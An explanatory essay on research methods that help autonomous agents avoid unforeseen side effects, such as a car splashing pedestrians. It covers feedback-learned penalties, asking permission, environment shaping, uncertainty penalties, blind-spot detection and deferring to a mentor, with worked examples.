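A self-driving car that speeds through puddles arrives sooner but may splash people on the pavement. If its designers never thought about splashing, nothing in the car's reward discourages it. The car could still learn to slow down if somebody told it about the splashes. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed that agents learn a penalty from such feedback after deployment. The same researchers tested the method more fully in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

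The feedback comes from outside the agent's model, so the agent does not have to predict the splash or even observe it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their earlier survey that observing the conditions that lead to the harm may be enough.

### Learning the penalty from people

The agent first collects feedback on its actions. It then trains a model on this feedback to predict penalties from features such as the agent's speed and whether there is a puddle ahead. This lets the agent apply the feedback to situations nobody has commented on. Finally, it makes a new plan that accounts for the predicted penalties.

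In this last step, the agent first works out the best result it could achieve on the task. It then looks for the plan with the smallest penalty among those that fall short of that result by no more than a fixed amount, called the slack. A user can therefore limit the delay in minutes without deciding how many minutes avoiding a splash is worth. However, the agent will use all of the slack even if doing so reduces the harm only slightly.

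Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all the side effects. They solve the task once with every action available and again with the harmful actions forbidden, and take the difference. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest route without a splash takes 23, the slack is 3 minutes. If every route causes some harm, a person has to choose the slack.

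They tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, a car paid 1 for each fast move and 2 for each slow one. Driving fast through a puddle had a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. In the other, a robot pushed a box across a floor where some surfaces, such as a rug, were easy to dirty. The researchers compared several kinds of simulated human feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
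|---|---|---|
| Random queries | gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | people can rarely give exact figures |
| Approval | accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | a strict reviewer's answers do not separate mild from severe harm, and a lenient reviewer lets mild harm pass |
| Corrections | watches the agent and stops it when it does something unacceptable | needs constant supervision |
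| Demonstrations | performs the task while the agent watches | gives no information about situations the person never enters |

Corrections worked with relatively little feedback. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced harm after 500 answers, but demonstrations did not always help, even when the agent saw more of them. More slack generally reduced harm, with little loss in task performance.

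The researchers also tested the impact penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, which they had to change to fit these worlds. With a damage model learned from random queries, the penalty did poorly no matter how much feedback the agent received. With a perfect damage model, it did much better, and sometimes matched an agent that knew about every side effect in advance. The penalty therefore depended heavily on the damage model, but because of the changes, this is not a direct test of relative reachability.

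The feedback method covers only harms that appear immediately after an action and always follow it in the same circumstances, so it doesn't apply to oil that reaches a spring years later. Saisubramanian and colleagues also exclude safety-critical harms because the method gives the task priority.

### The same penalty at every puddle

In these experiments, the agents had features for everything that affected the penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the puddles and pedestrians from the car's state representation, so that it could learn the penalty only from its own speed. The feedback now seemed inconsistent, because the car was penalized for driving fast in some places but not in others that looked the same to it. The car became worse at avoiding harm, and so did the box-pushing robot when it lost the feature for the floor surface.

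When one state in the model covers several real situations, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty, which is the average weighted by how often each situation occurs. In an invented example, a pedestrian stands by one puddle in ten, and the penalty is 50 for splashing someone and 8 for taking a detour. A car whose model includes pedestrians learns a splash penalty of 50 at puddles with a pedestrian and zero at the rest, so it detours only where someone is standing. A car whose model omits pedestrians learns a splash penalty of 5 at every puddle, so it never detours, because 5 is less than the detour penalty of 8.

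| Behaviour over 100 puddles | Detours | Splashed pedestrians | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour only where there is a pedestrian | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Never detour | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Always detour | 100 | 0 | 800 |

More feedback would not help, because the learned penalty of 5 is already the correct average. Never detouring is the car's best policy given what it can distinguish. If the penalty for a splash were 100 instead of 50, the learned penalty would rise to 10 and the car would detour at every puddle, though 90 of every 100 detours would be unnecessary.

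Slack doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the car has a slack of 80 for every 100 puddles, which is enough for ten detours. Suppose also that at ten of those puddles it would splash a pedestrian. A car that can detect pedestrians avoids all ten splashes, while one that can't has to choose its detours blindly and avoids one on average.

Feedback still gives the car more than its own model could, because the learned penalty includes the average harm to pedestrians.

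### Asking which features may change

An agent can ask for permission instead of waiting for feedback. In a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, described in the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent's model marks the features that people might not want changed. The agent first looks for a plan that leaves all of them alone. If it finds one, it carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person which features it may change and plans again. It can ask about only a limited number of features, so it chooses questions that minimise its worst-case regret, roughly the most reward it could lose by asking about the wrong ones. In a 2020 extension, the agent also checks whether it can avoid side effects at all, and stops work if it can't.

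Asking before changing a feature protects it even when nobody has said whether it matters, as long as the designer has included it in the model and marked it as uncertain. The agent cannot ask about a feature that is missing from its model. If the delivery agent has no variable for the camp, the route through the camp changes no feature in its model, so it takes that route without asking.

An open question, such as "Is there anything on this route that I should avoid?", would not require a variable for the camp. But the agent would have to turn the answer into something its planner can use. If the planner can only represent roads, it could treat the whole road as closed but could not plan a path between the tents.

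### Changing the surroundings

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested environment shaping, their workaround in which a designer rearranges the agent's surroundings. The agent shows the designer a few examples of how it would do its task. The designer estimates the harm, then chooses the change with the largest reduction in harm minus its cost. The agent makes a new plan, and the designer keeps the change only if the agent can still do its task and causes less harm.

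In one test, a box-pushing robot's model had no variables for a rug or a vase. A simulated designer could choose from 24 changes, such as moving the vase into a corner or covering the rug with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five sample routes, the designer found a change that prevented all the damage without altering the robot's route. Learning from feedback failed on the same task because the robot's model lacked the necessary features and the robot was not allowed to take a longer route.

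In a second test, a car drove over potholes that its model did not include. Filling a pothole cost 2 units, while lowering the speed limit cost 0.5 units for each pothole in the area. When the designer could try every available change, ten sample routes were enough to prevent all the damage. With a limit of four changes, the designer prevented only some of it.

A city could likewise drain its puddles, and a barrier could close the road through the camp. The agent would not need to know the reason for these changes, but someone else would, and in the experiments the designer already had a complete list of side effects and their penalties. The changes can also cause harm; for example, a barrier that keeps the delivery agent away might also block an ambulance. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may interfere with other agents or cause new side effects when the agent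 takes on a different task.

### A robot that avoided uncertainty and hit more obstacles

Another possible safeguard is to penalise an agent for entering situations where its model's predictions are uncertain. This appears to need neither human feedback nor a list of harms. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) compares this approach with three penalties more closely tied to collisions. None of the four is an impact penalty, because none compares the action with a baseline, but the experiment tests which kinds of information can warn a planner of harm.

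A simulated robot had to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It measured distances with lidar, which uses laser beams. At each step, the planner used a learned model to simulate 50 possible sequences of ten actions, then began the one with the lowest score. The score depended mainly on the remaining distance to the goal and included a weighted penalty for risk.

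The uncertainty penalty measured how much several predictions of the same future differed. The collision predictor was a small neural network trained on about 50,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The other two penalties used the time until the robot would come within 0.4 metres of an obstacle and the shortest lidar distance along the planned path. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

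| Penalty | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The uncertainty penalty failed because the model's uncertainty was often high in the wrong places. Its predictions disagreed most in open areas where it had little training data. Uncertainty was lower near moving obstacles, which were easy to predict once the robot had seen them. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. According to Wang, the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow corridors.

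A missing feature may produce no uncertainty. If every copy of a model omits the camp, the copies can make identical predictions about what will happen on the road through it.

Better predictions did not make the robot much safer either. When Wang increased the training data for one model from 25 episodes to 400, its prediction error fell by a factor of 3.4, but the robot's collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

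The evidence that the uncertainty penalty made things worse is weaker than the evidence that the lidar penalty helped. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference as large as the one between 26% and 34% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting conditions for each penalty, which may make the comparison more sensitive. However, Wang reports a significance test only for the difference between the uncertainty penalty and the collision predictor.

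The results for the four penalties also come from a single simulated setting, reported in a workshop paper from a machine-learning conference. Wang limits the claim to tasks where the agent cannot observe everything and a small change in movement can cause sudden harm, and notes that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results in simpler tasks.

The planner calculates the lidar penalty from predicted lidar readings, although Wang describes it as feedback from the world. It measures the distance from the robot's predicted positions to obstacles on the current map, assuming those obstacles stay still. The penalty therefore still depends on the model's prediction of where the robot will go. It also suits this task unusually well, because it measures almost exactly what counts as a collision, which is coming too close to an obstacle.

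The result for the collision predictor is harder to explain. It scored a random step that ended in a collision as riskier than a random safe step 97% of the time. Yet Wang lists its inputs as the robot's position, heading, velocities and chosen action, with nothing about the obstacles, which were in different places in every episode. Other researchers would need to reproduce this result before relying on it.

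A lidar penalty could protect the camp without a concept of tents, because tents are solid and reflect laser beams, but it would not protect the groundwater beneath them. A predictor trained on outcome labels could cover harms of any kind, but only if somebody recorded them. Recording collisions was easy in Wang's simulation because each one ended the episode. A delivery agent can flatten a camp and keep driving, so the harm might go unrecorded.

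### Learning when to ask for help

People's feedback can also teach an agent where its judgement is unreliable. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car can't distinguish traffic with an ambulance from traffic without one, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over.

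A blind spot is a state in the agent's model that covers at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable. One bad outcome therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of good outcomes can prove that it is safe. In the puddle example, ten puddles in a row would have no pedestrian about 35% of the time.

The agent does not average the good and bad outcomes into a penalty. It learns the probability that each state is a blind spot and asks for help where that probability is high. Suppose the car can ask a passenger to look for pedestrians, at a cost of 2. If it asks at every puddle and detours only when necessary, the average cost per puddle is

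$$2+0.1\times 8=2.8$$

This is less than the 5 the car would lose on average by driving through, or the 8 it would lose by always detouring. The car's model still has no feature for pedestrians, but the passenger can see them.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In one, based on *Flappy Bird*, the agent flew between pipes made of steel or copper but could not tell which was which. It lost 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. The table shows the results when the simulated helper objected only to serious mistakes.

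| When the agent asked for help | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Where corrections suggested a blind spot | −125 | 14% |
| Where its action differed from a demonstration | −186 | 23% |
| Where a reviewer also judged the difference unacceptable | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections avoided much of the loss with relatively few questions, but the agent still did far worse than one that always asked. Demonstrations followed by a review did worse than never asking. The expert flew low from the start, so it never showed what happened higher up. The reviewer then judged the agent's different opening moves acceptable, so the agent stopped asking, flew high and ran into danger.

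The method assumes that blind spots are related to something the agent can observe. A car with no feature for ambulances might still learn to ask for help near large vehicles. If the road beside the camp looks like every other road, the agent has to ask for help on all of them or risk missing the camp.

### Deferring to a mentor before anything goes wrong

Methods that learn from feedback usually need a harmful outcome, or at least someone who recognises an unacceptable action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid causing a catastrophe even once. From many possible models of the world, the agent keeps the most probable ones until together they account for a chosen share $\beta$ of its belief. It judges each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts. It lets a trusted mentor choose when the mentor seems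 likely to do much better or when every plan looks worthless.

The proof considers an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent driving into a particular field. Alongside the true model of the world, the agent also considers a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent has observed can rule out the twin, since the two models differ only after $E$. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin in its set, it will avoid the field or let the mentor decide. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

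$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and $c_E$ is its initial belief in the twin divided by $w(\mu)$. If their product is 0.01, for example, a $\beta$ of 0.999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%, and a $\beta$ of 0.9999 raises this to 99%. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

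The agent needs no description of what makes an event bad, so it could avoid harming the camp because neither it nor the mentor had ever driven into that field. But the agent's actions and observations must be enough to determine whether the event has happened. If the mentor once drove through the field when it was empty, driving through it is no longer new. Driving through while people are camping there may still be new, but the theorem does not cover that event if the agent's observations never reveal the camp.

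The method also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the general version requires too much computation to use. The mentor must be safe too, but need not be able to spot danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in someone else's plan but still be very unlikely to carry it out.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, the rate of questions can fall to zero over time without making catastrophe almost certain. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the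 approach to environments with infinitely many states by letting the agent apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. If the agent measures similarity by features that omit the camp, it may apply advice about an empty field to an occupied one.

### Harm that nobody reports

Feedback can fail even when the agent has all the right features. Suppose the car can detect pedestrians, but only one splashed pedestrian in twenty complains. If the car treats silence as proof that no harm occurred, it learns a penalty of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 for splashing someone. This is less than the penalty for a detour, so it splashes every pedestrian. It would detour only if more than 16% of them complained. A designer who knew the reporting rate could correct the penalty by dividing 2.5 by 0.05, but not if nobody ever complained.

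Wang recommends testing any warning signal against recorded outcomes before using it. Such a test would have shown that the uncertainty penalty was only slightly better than chance at identifying collisions. But the test counts unrecorded harm as safe, so a signal that misses the same harms as the records can pass.

Designers can learn from public reports about problems they would not otherwise hear of. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a public collection of side effects from news and scientific reports, with a form for adding new cases. In one of the survey's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. The woman could report what had happened, but an animal such as a beaver cannot, and a villager whose well is dry may not know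 the cause.

Detecting some harms requires a measurement that does not depend on a complaint. A gauge in the village well would record a falling water level even if nobody connected the drop with the irrigation pumps. Inspectors could also visit a random sample of the places where an agent works, including those it considers safe. If the agent had damaged 1% of sites, 50 random inspections would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one damaged site, and 300 about a 95% chance. To show that the agent was responsible, the inspectors would also need records from before it arrived, or from similar places where it had not worked.

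Someone still has to decide what gauges and inspections will measure. An inspector who checks wells will not notice that a spring in the next valley has stopped flowing. If nobody knows the spring exists, the remaining protection is for the agent to avoid unfamiliar actions, which no longer helps once pumping becomes routine.
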